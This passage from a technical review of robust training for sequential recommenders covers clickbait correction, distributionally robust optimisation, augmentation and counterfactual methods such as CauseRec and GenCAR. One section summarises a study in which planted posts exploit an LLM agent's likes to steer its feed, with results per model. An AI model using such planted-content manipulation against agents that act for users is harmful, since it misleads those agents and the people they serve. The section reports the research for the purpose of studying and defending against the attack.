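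Wang and colleagues estimate how strongly an item's title and cover alone would attract the user, then subtract that effect from the item's score. This raised NDCG at 10 for liked items by 11% on TikTok and 7% on a news site. Recommending less clickbait should reduce how much enters future histories, but the method doesn't remove clickbait from existing ones.

RETURN might not remove clickbait either. Campers click on clickbait aimed at them, so it occurs alongside tents and sleeping bags in the reference, which counts clicks whether or not people were satisfied. The experiments don't test this case, because CheatAgent chose its items to mislead P5, not to attract people.

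Platforms have little direct evidence for correcting the counts. In *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026), a satisfaction questionnaire reached only about 0.5% of video views. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025) found that more than 95% of users reported at most 1% of the videos they saw.

Users can correct some of the effect through their own behaviour. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026), an audit of TikTok, videos on a chosen topic made up 30.5% of the feed for an account that kept watching them and 16% for an account whose viewing behaviour signalled disinterest.

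### An agent trapped by its own likes

The user may also be an AI agent. Some people let agents such as OpenClaw manage their social media accounts, and an agent's likes influence what it sees next. *The Like Trap* (Xing, He and Li, 2026) studied whether an attacker could exploit this loop just by publishing posts.

They simulated a feed based on OASIS, a social media simulator. It scores a post p for a user u as

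s(u, p) = sim(u, p) × (1 + average of sim(p, q) over the last five liked posts q)

where sim is cosine similarity between vectors computed from the text of the posts and of the user's profile. Suppose a planted post has a similarity of 0.70 to the profile and an ordinary post has 0.80. Without any likes, the ordinary post ranks higher. If the recent likes have an average similarity of 0.95 to the planted post and 0.60 to the ordinary one, the planted post scores 0.70 × 1.95 = 1.37 and the ordinary one 0.80 × 1.60 = 1.28.

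The attacker knows the text of the user's profile but not which model runs the agent, and can publish posts only once. For each of 50 profiles, the researchers added 200 planted posts to 2,000 ordinary ones. The planted posts fell into five groups by similarity to the profile, from very similar to clearly less similar. In each of 400 rounds, the agent saw ten posts drawn at random from the 100 with the highest scores, and could like any of them.

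| Agent's model | Round in which the least similar group first filled half the feed | Planted posts recommended because of likes | Of these, liked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 179 | 57 | 44 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 188 | 48 | 35 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 209 | 49 | 32 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 222 | 68 | 57 |
| GPT-5.4 | 234 | 53 | 40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 247 | 55 | 37 |

The figures are averages per user, rounded to whole numbers. The middle column counts planted posts that became candidates even though their similarity to the profile was too low for the top 100. The groups appeared roughly in order of similarity, as each round of likes made the next group more likely to appear.

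The attack worked even though the planted posts weren't especially appealing, because the recommender multiplied the effect of each like. GPT-5.4-nano liked 12.3% of the ordinary posts it saw and 9.0% to 13.7% of the planted ones, depending on how they were written.

Likes can pull the feed some distance from the profile, but not to any subject the attacker wants. If a planted post has similarity f to the profile, and all the recent likes are almost identical to that post, it scores about 2f. Under Xing and colleagues' simplifying assumptions, an ordinary post with similarity σ scores σ(1 + σf). The planted post can therefore keep its place only if f is at least σ/(2 − σ²), which is 0.59 when σ is 0.8.

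Part of the drift may instead occur because the simulation removes posts once the agent has liked them, so the most suitable ordinary posts gradually run out. But giving past likes more weight in the formula made the later groups appear sooner, which supports the researchers' explanation.

Xing and colleagues repeated the experiment with an OpenClaw agent running on DeepSeek V4 Flash, and planted posts again took up a large share of the feed. In a separate test, telling an agent to prefer novelty greatly reduced the effect. The experiments all used a simulation without other users, popularity or posting dates, and the recommender used only text similarity. Real platforms combine many more signals, so the attack might be weaker there.

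The study tested no defence, and RETURN seems poorly suited to this attack. New posts have no counts in its reference, so it couldn't distinguish planted posts from genuine new ones. Up-to-date counts may not help, because each planted post resembles those the agent liked just before it, and once planted posts make up most of the recent likes, the ordinary posts look out of place.

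## Genuine histories unlike the training data: distributionally robust training

Suppose Ana buys a pram after five camping purchases. RETURN would probably remove the pram as a misfit, and the recommender would keep suggesting camping gear, although the pram is the best evidence of what she needs next. This would happen because the training data contain too few users who bought camping gear and then baby products.

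Such changes can also be regular. *Test-Time Alignment for Tracking User Interest Shifts in Sequential Recommendation* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who looks at study books on weekdays and sports equipment at weekends. A model that has learned the weekday pattern keeps recommending books on Saturday, and deleting the first sports item from the history would prolong the mistake.

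### How quickly accuracy falls

Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a new distribution μ has moved from an old one μ₀:

D(μ‖μ₀) = Σ μ(v) log( μ(v)/μ₀(v) )

Here μ₀(v) is item v's share of past sales, μ(v) is its share now, and the sum runs over all items. Suppose a shop sells only headlamps and torches, and their shares change from 50% each to 20% for headlamps and 80% for torches. The divergence is 0.2 log 0.4 + 0.8 log 1.6 = 0.19. It is 0 when no shares have changed, and infinite if any item that sells now had no sales before.

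*A Generic Learning Framework for Sequential Recommendation with Distribution Shifts* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2023) divided purchases from the YooChoose dataset into four consecutive periods, trained GRU4Rec on the first and tested it on the other three. Over those three periods, the KL divergence from the first period rose steadily, within a range of about 3 to 5, and the Hit Ratio at 20 fell sharply.

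*Efficient Dataset Selection for Continual Adaptation of Generative Recommenders* (2026) measures how the performance of HSTU, a recommender trained on interactions from before 2022, declined over time. HSTU's NDCG at 10 was 3% below its initial score after one week, 8% below after one month, and substantially lower after one and three years. A platform with similar data could avoid most of this loss by retraining every week.

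Two studies of industrial data disagree about whether the changes accumulate. *Knowledge-Geometry Decoupling* (2026) reports that the distribution of interactions across items kept moving away from that of a fixed reference day. *ELBO_TDS* (2025) reports large short-term fluctuations that stayed bounded and accumulated little. The studies may disagree because they measured different things. Broader features of users and items can stay fairly stable even as individual items come and go.

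### Training for the worst nearby mixture

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over past data, so a rare type of customer has little effect on the model. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) minimises the highest average loss over all distributions close to the past one:

min over θ of [ max E_μ(ℓ), over every μ with D(μ‖μ₀) ≤ ρ ]

Here θ is the model's parameters, ℓ is the loss on an example and E_μ is the average under μ. The nominal distribution μ₀ is the starting point, and the radius ρ is the largest shift from it that the training allows for.

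Ideally μ₀ would be close to the future data, which is not yet available. Yang and colleagues' method, DROS, estimates μ₀ from the smoothed frequency of each item in the training data. They argue that popularity changes gradually, so the recent past should be a reasonable guide. When they reversed the estimate and gave rare items the highest probability, accuracy fell steeply.

This nominal distribution is the same for every user, so it suits a change in what the whole shop sells better than a change in one person's tastes. DROS can help with Ana's pram only if some campers in the training data also bought baby goods.

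DROS uses a squared-error loss, ℓ = (y − t)², where y is the predicted score and the target t is 1 for the true next item and 0 for other items.

### Where the exponential weights come from

To find the worst distribution, let η = μ/μ₀ be the factor by which it raises or lowers an example's share. The problem is to maximise

E(ηℓ), subject to E(η log η) ≤ ρ and E(η) = 1

with all averages taken over μ₀. The first condition is the limit on KL divergence, and the second makes the new shares add up to 1. Attaching multipliers β and γ to the two conditions and setting the derivative with respect to η to zero gives

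ℓ − β(log η + 1) − γ = 0

So log η equals ℓ/β plus a constant. The condition E(η) = 1 determines that constant, which gives

η = exp(ℓ/β) / E(exp(ℓ/β))

An example's weight therefore grows exponentially with its loss. Each increase of β in the loss multiplies the weight by e, or about 2.7.

Substituting these weights back turns the worst average loss into the minimum over β of β log E(exp(ℓ/β)) + βρ. Searching for the best β throughout training would be unstable, so DROS fixes it at a constant β₀. The term β₀ρ then has no effect on the parameters and drops out, leaving

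L_DRO = β₀ log E(exp(ℓ/β₀))

DROS adds this worst-case loss, weighted by α, to the ordinary loss, because training only for the worst case could make the model less accurate in the usual case.

### Choosing the radius

The radius no longer appears in the formula, but β₀ controls it. Suppose the training data contain three kinds of purchase by campers. The table shows the worst distribution for three values of β₀.

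| Next purchase | Loss | Past share | Share, β₀ = 10 | Share, β₀ = 1 | Share, β₀ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More camping gear | 0.1 | 70% | 68.9% | 57.3% | 9.2% |
| Cycling gear | 0.5 | 20% | 20.5% | 24.4% | 19.3% |
| Baby goods | 0.9 | 10% | 10.7% | 18.2% | 71.5% |
| Average loss | – | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.75 |
| KL divergence from past | – | 0 | 0.0004 | 0.044 | 1.21 |

The last row shows the radius that each β₀ implies. With β₀ = 10 the weights hardly change, while with β₀ = 0.2 the model would train mainly on campers who bought baby goods. When Yang and colleagues varied β₀ from 0.001 to 1,000, large values gave about the same accuracy as ordinary training, and very small ones made accuracy collapse.

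For their main results, they searched values of β₀ from 0.5 to 1.5 and of α from 0.1 to 0.5. They therefore tuned the radius rather than basing it on a measurement of how fast the data change. The radius also changes during training because it depends on how much the losses differ from one another.

Yang and colleagues prove that, with enough training data, the loss on any distribution within the radius is unlikely to be much higher than the DRO loss. But if squared errors are between 0 and 1, even β₀ = 0.5 implies a radius of at most about 0.47, far below the divergence of 3 or more that they measured on YooChoose. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the kind of shift that motivated the method, and the case for DROS rests on its experimental results.

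### Gains by model and dataset

The main tests trained on the first 80% of histories by date and tested on the last 10%. KuaiRec contains short-video viewing data, and RetailRocket contains product views from an online shop. Caser is an older sequential recommender. The table gives the Hit Ratio at 20. The ordinary loss in these results is binary cross-entropy, the type LoRec uses.

| Model and dataset | Ordinary training | Best rival method | DROS |
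|---|---|---|---|
| GRU4Rec, YooChoose | 0.0389 | 0.0445 | 0.0506 |
| GRU4Rec, KuaiRec | 0.0332 | 0.0370 | 0.0437 |
| GRU4Rec, RetailRocket | 0.0686 | 0.0978 | 0.1308 |
| Caser, YooChoose | 0.0406 | 0.0465 | 0.0471 |
| Caser, KuaiRec | 0.0288 | 0.0371 | 0.0384 |
| Caser, RetailRocket | 0.0532 | 0.0773 | 0.0957 |
| SASRec, YooChoose | 0.0368 | 0.0452 | 0.0488 |
| SASRec, KuaiRec | 0.0392 | 0.0425 | 0.0448 |
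| SASRec, RetailRocket | 0.0807 | 0.1155 | 0.1304 |

DROS did best in every comparison. Its gain over ordinary training was 14% to 33% on YooChoose and KuaiRec and 62% to 91% on RetailRocket. Its gain over the next-best method, usually CL4SRec, was 1% to 34%. CL4SRec trains the model to give similar vectors to altered copies of the same history.

It isn't clear how much of the gain comes from handling changes in the data over time. DROS helped most on RetailRocket, which has about 6 interactions per item, compared with 57 for YooChoose and 102 for KuaiRec. Extra weight on hard examples might help when data is this sparse, even if nothing had changed between training and testing. A test on data from the same period as the training data would separate the two explanations, but Yang and colleagues don't report one.

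When the four-period experiment was repeated with GRU4Rec and SASRec, DROS raised the Hit Ratio in all three later periods, by 21% to 53% on YooChoose and 24% to 49% on KuaiRec. The improvement therefore lasts as the data change, even if distribution shift isn't its only cause.

### Errors and new items

An accidental tap is hard to predict, so it has a high loss and DRO gives it a high weight. In the earlier example, a tap with a loss of 0.9 would count as much as a real purchase of baby goods. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Distributionally Robust Graph Out-of-Distribution Recommendation via Diffusion Model*, using Yelp2018 and LightGCN, a model that doesn't use the order of purchases. Once noise exceeded 20% of the data, LightGCN with DRO did worse than plain LightGCN. Fake accounts can also benefit from this weighting.

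KL divergence also requires overlap between old and new data. An item with no past sales has zero probability under μ₀, and no finite weight can raise it. Zhao and colleagues therefore use the Sinkhorn distance, which measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. Under this measure, a shift from headlamps to a new type of torch is smaller than a shift from headlamps to prams.

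Their method, DRGO, also removes noise from the user and item vectors and discourages extreme weights. On the Food dataset, with later interactions as the test data, it raised Recall at 20 from LightGCN's 0.0404 to 0.0497, compared with 0.0436 for the best earlier method. Much of this advantage came from the noise removal, since DRGO scored 0.0448 without it.

DRO needs a definition of which shifts are plausible, and causal methods such as *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Distributionally Robust Generative Recommendation* (2026) need assumptions about what causes those shifts. Two simpler approaches need neither.

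### Training for missing purchases

Suppose Ana buys her camping stove from another shop, so her history here contains only a tent and a sleeping bag. In ordinary training, the only target for that input is the stove, so the model recommends something she already owns. *Robust Training of Sequential Recommender Systems with Missing Input Data* (Siciliano, Lagziel and colleagues, 2024) trains the model to predict several future items at once. For the same input, the targets could be the stove, the headlamp and the water filter.

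Treating these targets equally would make the model less likely to rank the true next item first. The researchers therefore add a margin loss for each pair of targets:

max(0, x_later − x_earlier + m)

Here x_later and x_earlier are the scores of the later and earlier purchases, and m is the required gap. If the stove scores 0.70, the headlamp scores 0.65 and m is 0.1, the penalty is 0.05. The penalty is zero once the headlamp's score is at least 0.1 below the stove's.

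The next table gives NDCG at 10 after removing the latest items from each test history. TiSASRec is a version of SASRec that also uses the time between purchases. Each test ranked the correct item against only 100 random items.

| Dataset and model | None missing, ordinary | None missing, new | One missing, ordinary | One missing, new | Three missing, ordinary | Three missing, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
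| MovieLens-1M, GRU4Rec | 0.423 | 0.480 | 0.390 | 0.450 | 0.348 | 0.404 |
| MovieLens-1M, SASRec | 0.597 | 0.587 | 0.557 | 0.557 | 0.509 | 0.511 |
| MovieLens-1M, TiSASRec | 0.549 | 0.540 | 0.516 | 0.515 | 0.467 | 0.481 |
| Beauty, GRU4Rec | 0.468 | 0.469 | 0.454 | 0.462 | 0.350 | 0.394 |
| Beauty, SASRec | 0.468 | 0.464 | 0.450 | 0.450 | 0.385 | 0.426 |
| Beauty, TiSASRec | 0.467 | 0.469 | 0.447 | 0.460 | 0.367 | 0.429 |

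The new training helped most on Beauty when three items were missing, raising NDCG by 11% to 17%. On MovieLens-1M, it made little difference to SASRec. GRU4Rec became more accurate there but no less dependent on recent films, since three missing films lowered its NDCG by about 0.075 with either kind of training.

Siciliano and colleagues report an improvement of 230% with five items missing, but their largest increase, from 0.148 to 0.341, is an improvement of 130%. The new score is 2.3 times the original. This increase is on the Beauty dataset, where the median user has only five interactions, including the one the model has to predict. Removing five items leaves that user with no history, so the result mostly measures how well the model predicts what people buy in general.

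The experiments also show that these models rely heavily on the last item. With ordinary training, removing the latest film from a MovieLens-1M history pushed SASRec's former top recommendation down by more than 25 places on average. Training on several future items reduced the drop to five places or fewer. This helps when the latest item is missing or accidental. But if the latest item is Ana's pram, a model that depends less on it may take longer to recommend baby goods. The experiments removed recent items but didn't test users whose interests had changed, so they don't measure this delay.

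### Averaging over altered copies

Test-time augmentation leaves the trained model alone. It makes several altered copies of a history, runs the model on each and averages the predicted probabilities. Dang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Data Augmentation as Free Lunch*, compared ways of altering the copies, including:

- cropping the history to a continuous stretch
- shuffling part of it
- inserting related items
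- replacing items with similar ones
- hiding items behind a mask token

Replacing and hiding items worked best of these. Cropping often lost recent purchases, and shuffling disturbed their order. But replacing items requires a slow search for similar ones, and hiding them uses a mask token for which the models hadn't learned a useful vector. Dang and colleagues therefore introduced TNoise, which adds random numbers to the item vectors, and TMask-R, which removes random items instead of masking them.

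They made ten copies of each history. The table gives SASRec's Hit Ratio at 10, ranked against the whole catalogue, with CL4SRec for comparison.

| Dataset | Original history | TNoise | TMask-R | Retrained with CL4SRec | Retraining time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty | 0.0584 | 0.0653 | 0.0646 | 0.0721 | 37 minutes |
| Sports | 0.0317 | 0.0422 | 0.0432 | 0.0474 | 39 minutes |
| Home | 0.0160 | 0.0195 | 0.0197 | 0.0241 | 106 minutes |
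| Yelp | 0.0253 | 0.0293 | 0.0299 | 0.0353 | 959 minutes |

TMask-R raised the Hit Ratio by between 11% and 36% without retraining, though CL4SRec did better on every dataset. With GRU4Rec, TMask-R's gains were between 23% and 75%, while TNoise had almost no effect.

On Yelp, TMask-R increased the time to process all the test histories from 4.5 to 6.4 minutes, while replacing items took about 113 minutes. Ten copies require roughly ten times as many model calculations, so the small increase for TMask-R probably means that the hardware had spare capacity. Processing time might increase more on a busy platform with less spare capacity.

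The best setting for SASRec on Beauty and Sports removed 60% of the items from each copy. At that rate, Ana's pram would appear in about four of the ten copies, and the chance of it appearing in none is less than 1%. Averaging therefore weakens the influence of an unusual purchase but seldom eliminates it, whereas RETURN would probably remove the purchase from most or all of its copies.

Another experiment by Dang and colleagues gives evidence against removing only the unusual items. They used GPT-4 to identify the items that best represented each user's main preferences, then hid the other items first. This gave SASRec a Hit Ratio at 10 of 0.0574 on Beauty, slightly below the 0.0584 for unaltered histories. Hiding items at random gave 0.0603, and hiding the most representative items first gave 0.0537. The benefit seems to come from varied copies that keep some of the user's main interests,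 rather than from cleaning the history.

No single way of altering histories suits every user. *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* (Li and Zhang, 2026) grouped users in the Beauty dataset by history length. TMask-R raised SASRec's Hit Ratio at 10 from 0.0553 to 0.0632 for histories of up to eight items, but lowered it from 0.1197 to 0.1153 for histories of more than 20. Inserting related items instead raised the score for the long histories to 0.1242.

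AdaTTA trains a small network to choose one of eight alterations for each history, based on the history's length, diversity, noise level and vector. With SASRec, it improved the Hit Ratio at 10 by 0.7% to 5.3% over the best fixed alteration on each dataset. On the Home dataset, it took 0.93 minutes, compared with 0.63 for TMask-R.

None of these augmentation results directly measures resistance to change over time. The tests hold out each user's last item, whatever its date, so the training data can include other users' later behaviour. Siciliano and colleagues' tests have the same limitation. Splitting the data by date, as Yang and colleagues did, would show whether the gains persist when the whole population's behaviour has changed.

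Averaging also can't supply knowledge that the model lacks. If the training data contain almost nothing about prams, all ten copies still go through a model that has learned little about them. Zhang and colleagues' method, T²ARec, instead adjusts the model's parameters at inference time. It takes gradient steps on losses computed from the history alone. One of these losses compares the model's internal time steps with the actual gaps between purchases. The model can then adapt to a change of interest before the next round of training, but a false item in the history can also influence the parameters.

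## Counterfactual recommendation: CauseRec and GenCAR

Counterfactual recommenders are designed to learn about situations missing from the training data by estimating what a user would have chosen if one thing in their history or circumstances had been different. These methods add unrecorded examples, whereas worst-case reweighting only changes how much each recorded purchase counts. Influence functions are also counterfactual, but they estimate how the model would differ if it had been trained without a particular record.

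### Taste, environment and chance

Suppose the camping shop's home page showed Ana ten camping items last week and she clicked six. Her taste for camping gear explains some of those clicks, but so does the number of items on the page, and so does chance, such as a free evening. A structural causal model describes such causes with equations. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Causal Graph Collaborative Filtering*, write each equation in the form

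x ← f(pa(x), Z)

where pa(x) stands for the causes of x within the model and Z for influences from outside it. For Ana's clicks, a very simple version is

clicks = taste × items shown + chance

If Ana's earlier weeks suggest a taste of 0.5, the shop can ask how many items she would have clicked last week had the page shown only four. The answer takes three steps:

1. Infer the hidden causes. A taste of 0.5 predicts 5 clicks on ten items, so chance added 1.
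2. Change one cause. The number of items shown becomes 4, while taste and chance stay the same.
3. Predict again. Ana would have clicked 0.5 × 4 + 1 = 3 items.

The second step is an intervention, written do(items shown = 4), which sets the number of camping items on the page to four whatever the customer's taste. Looking up weeks when the page happened to show four could give a different result, because the shop may show fewer camping items to people who dislike camping. The shop could test the intervention by changing the page for a random group of customers. Those with a taste of 0.5 would click 2 items on average. The counterfactual answer is 3 because it keeps the extra click from Ana's week. No experiment can check that answer, since nobody can rerun the week.

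Most of the difficulty is in the first step. If the shop only knows about Ana's last week, her six clicks fit a taste of 0.6 with no luck just as well as a taste of 0.5 with one lucky click. The first explanation leads to a prediction of 2.4 clicks, instead of 3 with the second.

### How CauseRec edits a history

In *CauseRec*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2021) ask how a model's representation of a user would change if the user's history were different. During training, CauseRec divides each history into indispensable items, which are supposed to reflect the user's real interest, and dispensable ones. That interest is unknown, so CauseRec uses the item the user chose next as a guide. It scores each item in the history by its dot product with that next item and treats the top-scoring half as indispensable.

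Suppose Ana's history consists of a tent, a sleeping bag, a camping stove and a doll's house she bought as a gift. Her next purchase is a headlamp with the vector (0.9, 0.1).

| Item | Vector | Match with headlamp | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.82 | Indispensable |
| Sleeping bag | (0.8, 0.1) | 0.73 | Indispensable |
| Camping stove | (0.6, 0.4) | 0.58 | Dispensable |
| Doll's house | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.18 | Dispensable |

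The stove counts as dispensable only because the method always puts half the items in each group. Zhang and colleagues chose this rule mainly to stop either group from becoming too small.

CauseRec then makes altered copies of the history. It replaces half of the dispensable items to make a positive copy, which should show the same user taste, and half of the indispensable items to make a negative copy, which should show a different taste. The replacements come from other histories in recent training batches, so they are roughly random.

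The model that Zhang and colleagues used averages the item vectors and passes the result through a small neural network to get the user's vector. Without the network, Ana's vector is (0.60, 0.375). Replacing the doll's house with an opera recording at (0.3, 0.5) moves it to (0.65, 0.275), a distance of 0.11. Replacing the tent instead moves it to (0.45, 0.475), a distance of 0.18. The negative copy, which is the one without the tent, is already further away, and training will increase the difference.

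### What CauseRec trains the model to do

The training loss has three parts:

L = L_match + λ₁ L_co + λ₂ L_ii

L_co = Σ max(0, d(x, x⁺) − d(x, x⁻) + 1)

L_ii = Σ (1 − cos(x⁺, y)) + Σ max(0, cos(x⁻, y) − 0.5)

L_match is the ordinary loss for predicting the next item. In the other two terms, x is the user's original vector, x⁺ and x⁻ are the vectors of the positive and negative copies, y is the vector of the next item, and d is distance. The sums run over the copies, normally one positive and eight negative for each history. Both weights, λ₁ and λ₂, are 1.

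L_co is zero only when the negative copy is at least 1 further from the original than the positive copy is. For Ana's two copies, L_co is 0.11 − 0.18 + 1 = 0.93. L_ii pulls the positive copy towards the headlamp and pushes the negative copy away until the cosine similarity between the negative copy and the headlamp is at most 0.5. The positive copy adds 0.04 to L_ii and the negative copy adds 0.26.

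CauseRec carries out only part of a strict counterfactual. It changes the history and recomputes the user's vector, but it doesn't infer the hidden causes that produced the history. Instead, it assumes that replacing one half of the items leaves the user's taste unchanged and that replacing some of the other half changes it.

The labels also exist only during training, because the shop doesn't know Ana's next purchase when it makes a recommendation. CauseRec then runs as an ordinary recommender, with no extra computation, and the input includes the doll's house along with the rest of her history.

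### CauseRec's results

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on users whose histories were not in the training data. The best version also groups items into 20 broader interests and replaces some of those. Its Recall at 20 was 0.0623 on Amazon Books, 0.0591 on Yelp and 0.1359 on Gowalla, compared with 0.0549, 0.0534 and 0.1277 for the best competing method.

The next table shows what each loss contributes to Recall at 20 in the simpler version, which replaces only individual items.

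| Version | Yelp | Gowalla |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.0444 | 0.1208 |
| CauseRec | 0.0570 | 0.1315 |
| CauseRec without L_co | 0.0563 | 0.1286 |
| CauseRec without L_ii | 0.0518 | 0.1256 |

L_co is the part that most directly compares the altered histories with the original. Without it, the model kept 94% of its improvement on Yelp and 73% on Gowalla, so most of the gain in accuracy doesn't depend on this comparison.

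Recommendations also get worse if training relies too heavily on the assumption that dispensable items don't matter. With eight positive copies and one negative copy, Recall at 50 on Gowalla was 0.185, below the base model's 0.200. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the random replacements add noise, because the method treats the new history as equivalent to the old one when it may not be.

They also give an example from Amazon Books, in which a reader's history was mostly children's books and fiction, with a few biographies and reference books. The base model recommended some titles from the rarer categories, while CauseRec recommended children's books and fiction, which matched what the reader chose later. Zhang and colleagues treat the biographies as noise. But the reader may have had a real but smaller interest in biographies, in which case CauseRec, like RETURN, tends to suppress minor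 interests.

### When the user's taste really changes

CauseRec cannot represent a change in Ana's life, such as the pregnancy that might explain her pram. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2023) use pregnancy as an example in presenting Causal Disentangled Recommendation (CDR), which divides each history into a few consecutive periods called environments. In each period t, hidden circumstances E_t and the previous taste Z_(t−1) produce the current taste Z_t, which produces the purchases X_t.

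One neural network infers the user's circumstances from each period's purchases, and another updates the user's taste. If Ana bought a pram in the last period, the inferred circumstances change, and so does her taste. CDR also learns which parts of a taste affect which items, so a new interest in baby goods should raise their scores without changing the scores of tents. This separation of causes, called disentanglement, is meant to keep one change from affecting all of a user's recommendations.

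The researchers tested CDR on the last tenth of each user's history. It raised Recall at 10 by 19.5% on Yelp, 28.1% on Amazon books and 26.9% on Amazon electronics, compared with the best earlier method. They also retested CauseRec, which did worse than CDR on all three datasets and also worse than ACVAE, an earlier sequential model. Wang and colleagues think CauseRec may have misjudged which items were dispensable.

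CDR can also estimate what a user would choose in another user's circumstances. For two readers in the books dataset, the researchers swapped the inferred circumstances and computed new recommendations. The first reader received more fiction, which the second liked, and the second received some of the textbooks that the first liked. The result is reasonable, but it covers only one pair of users, and nobody can observe what either would have chosen in the other's circumstances.

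The learned separation was also fairly coarse. CDR worked best with only two categories of taste, although a bookshop has many more. Wang and colleagues conclude that categories of taste are hard to recover from interactions alone.

### How GenCAR builds its counterfactual examples

GenCAR, from September 2026, gives the environment a different role. In CDR, circumstances can change a user's taste. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *GenCAR*, assume that taste stays the same and that only the surroundings change, such as which items the platform shows or which are popular. An item j comes from the distribution

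p(j | z_c, z_e, η)

where z_c is the user's stable taste, z_e is the environment and η is chance. GenCAR assumes that this distribution and the distributions of taste and chance are the same in training and in use, so that the whole shift comes from z_e.

GenCAR then follows the three steps of a counterfactual. First, a neural network called the encoder infers taste, environment and chance from the user's history. Second, GenCAR replaces the inferred environment with the one in which it will make recommendations, keeping taste and chance fixed. Third, a language model predicts what the user would choose in that environment.

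The inferred taste is a vector of 64 numbers, which a language model can't read, so GenCAR finds the five catalogue items that best match it. It gives the language model descriptions of these items and of the new environment, and asks for suitable items from the catalogue. This step runs in advance, so users don't wait for it.

GenCAR next discards proposals that are too far from the inferred taste. It keeps item j only if

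1 − cos(e_j, z_c) ≤ δ

where e_j is the item's vector. The standard limit δ is 0.7, so an item needs a cosine similarity of at least 0.3. If Ana's inferred taste is (0.9, 0.1), a lantern at (0.8, 0.3) has a distance of 0.03 and passes. A pram at (0.1, 0.9) has a distance of 0.78, so the filter removes it. GenCAR suits a user whose surroundings have changed but whose taste has not, and Ana's pram is the opposite case.

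GenCAR uses the remaining proposals as training examples. It keeps the encoder fixed and adjusts the item vectors so that each proposed item scores higher for that user than an item the user hasn't interacted with. The trained system ranks items by z_c · e_j, so the new environment affects the ranking only through the adjusted item vectors.

In Coat, a small dataset about buying coats, bomber jackets made up 50% of one user's recorded interactions, for example. When GenCAR replaced the recorded environment with one that shows coats at random, bomber jackets made up 33% of the proposals. The rest were packable jackets, rain jackets and other jackets, and the user's held-out choices included two of these three types.

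### GenCAR's gains over its backbone

The backbone is the same recommender without the language model's examples. The table gives Recall at 10, averaged over three training runs.

| Dataset | What changed | Matrix factorisation | Backbone | GenCAR | Gain over backbone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-100K | Time period | 0.0409 | 0.0856 | 0.0950 | 11.0% |
| Coat | Which items users saw | 0.0726 | 0.0639 | 0.0761 | 19.1% |
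| Amazon-Book | Item popularity | 0.0002 | 0.0046 | 0.0066 | 43.5% |

GenCAR beat the backbone in all nine combinations of dataset and training run. On Coat, however, the backbone was less accurate than plain matrix factorisation, which GenCAR beat by only about 5%. On Amazon-Book, the largest gain is very small in absolute terms. GenCAR's item vectors there start from text descriptions, which probably helps a lot when most books have few readers.

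The improvement was also concentrated at the top of the list. Recall at 20 rose by only 2.1% on MovieLens-100K and 3.6% on Coat, but by 39.5% on Amazon-Book.

CDR did poorly in these tests, with a Recall at 10 of 0.0300 on MovieLens-100K and 0.0518 on Coat, both below matrix factorisation. CauseRec had also looked weaker in the CDR researchers' tests. Published gains for this kind of method seem to depend heavily on the datasets and on who tunes the models.

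TALLRec, which runs a language model for every recommendation, had slightly higher Recall at 10 than GenCAR on Amazon-Book (0.0070) but lower on the other two datasets. On Coat, it took about 5.4 seconds per user, compared with less than a millisecond for GenCAR.

### Where the gains come from

The content of the language model's proposals matters, not just the number of training examples they add. Wang and colleagues tested this on Coat by adding the same number of random examples instead. Recall at 10 was 0.0720 with the language model's proposals, 0.0653 with examples that favoured unpopular items, and 0.0641 with random examples.

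Results also varied with the choice of language model. In another comparison on Coat, DeepSeek-Chat's proposals raised Recall at 10 by 8.0%, V4-Pro's by 11.5% and V4-Flash's by 18.7%. V4-Pro and V4-Flash both proposed only items absent from the observed training data, so the novelty of the proposals doesn't explain the difference between those two. Coat has only 290 users, so some of this variation may be noise.

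The researchers also tested the separation of taste from environment. With the original version of the backbone, the counterfactual examples gave almost no gain. After the researchers changed the training to stabilise the separation, the gain rose to about 8%. This suggests that GenCAR needs a stable separation, but it is not evidence that the separation is correct.

The method also needs proposals for most users. On Steam, the language model provided proposals for only 38% of the 2,664 test users. Recall at 10 was 0.0409 with GenCAR's training and 0.0411 without it. A variant that puts the proposed items directly into the list raised recall to 0.0449, but GenCAR's statistical guarantee doesn't cover that variant.

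### A statistical test for each recommendation

A ranking always has a top ten, even if none of the ten items suits the user. GenCAR therefore adds a test that can reject some or all of these items. The test limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of served items that are unsuitable.

First, the language model labels a sample of user-item pairs, giving each an alignment score from 0 to 1. Scores below 0.85 count as misaligned. GenCAR then trains a small predictor on some of these labels to score new pairs without the language model, and keeps a separate group of users for calibration.

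For a new candidate, GenCAR counts how many misaligned calibration pairs the predictor scored at least as highly. If there are n misaligned pairs and m of them did at least as well, the p-value is

p = (1 + m)/(1 + n)

A low p-value means that few misaligned pairs look as good as the candidate. If the candidate beats all 99 misaligned calibration pairs, its p-value is 1/100 = 0.01.

When GenCAR tests many candidates at once, some misaligned items will get low p-values by luck. GenCAR corrects for this with the Benjamini–Hochberg rule, which sorts the N p-values from lowest to highest and compares the k-th with αk/N, where α is the accepted false discovery rate. GenCAR then serves the candidate with the last p-value within its limit and every candidate before it. Here are five candidates with α = 10%.

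| Misaligned pairs scoring at least as well | p-value | Limit | Within limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 99 | 0.01 | 0.02 | Yes |
| 2 of 99 | 0.03 | 0.04 | Yes |
| 4 of 99 | 0.05 | 0.06 | Yes |
| 19 of 99 | 0.20 | 0.08 | No |
| 59 of 99 | 0.60 | 0.10 | No |

GenCAR serves the first three items. If the second p-value had been 0.045, above its limit of 0.04, GenCAR would still have served that item because the third p-value is within its own limit.

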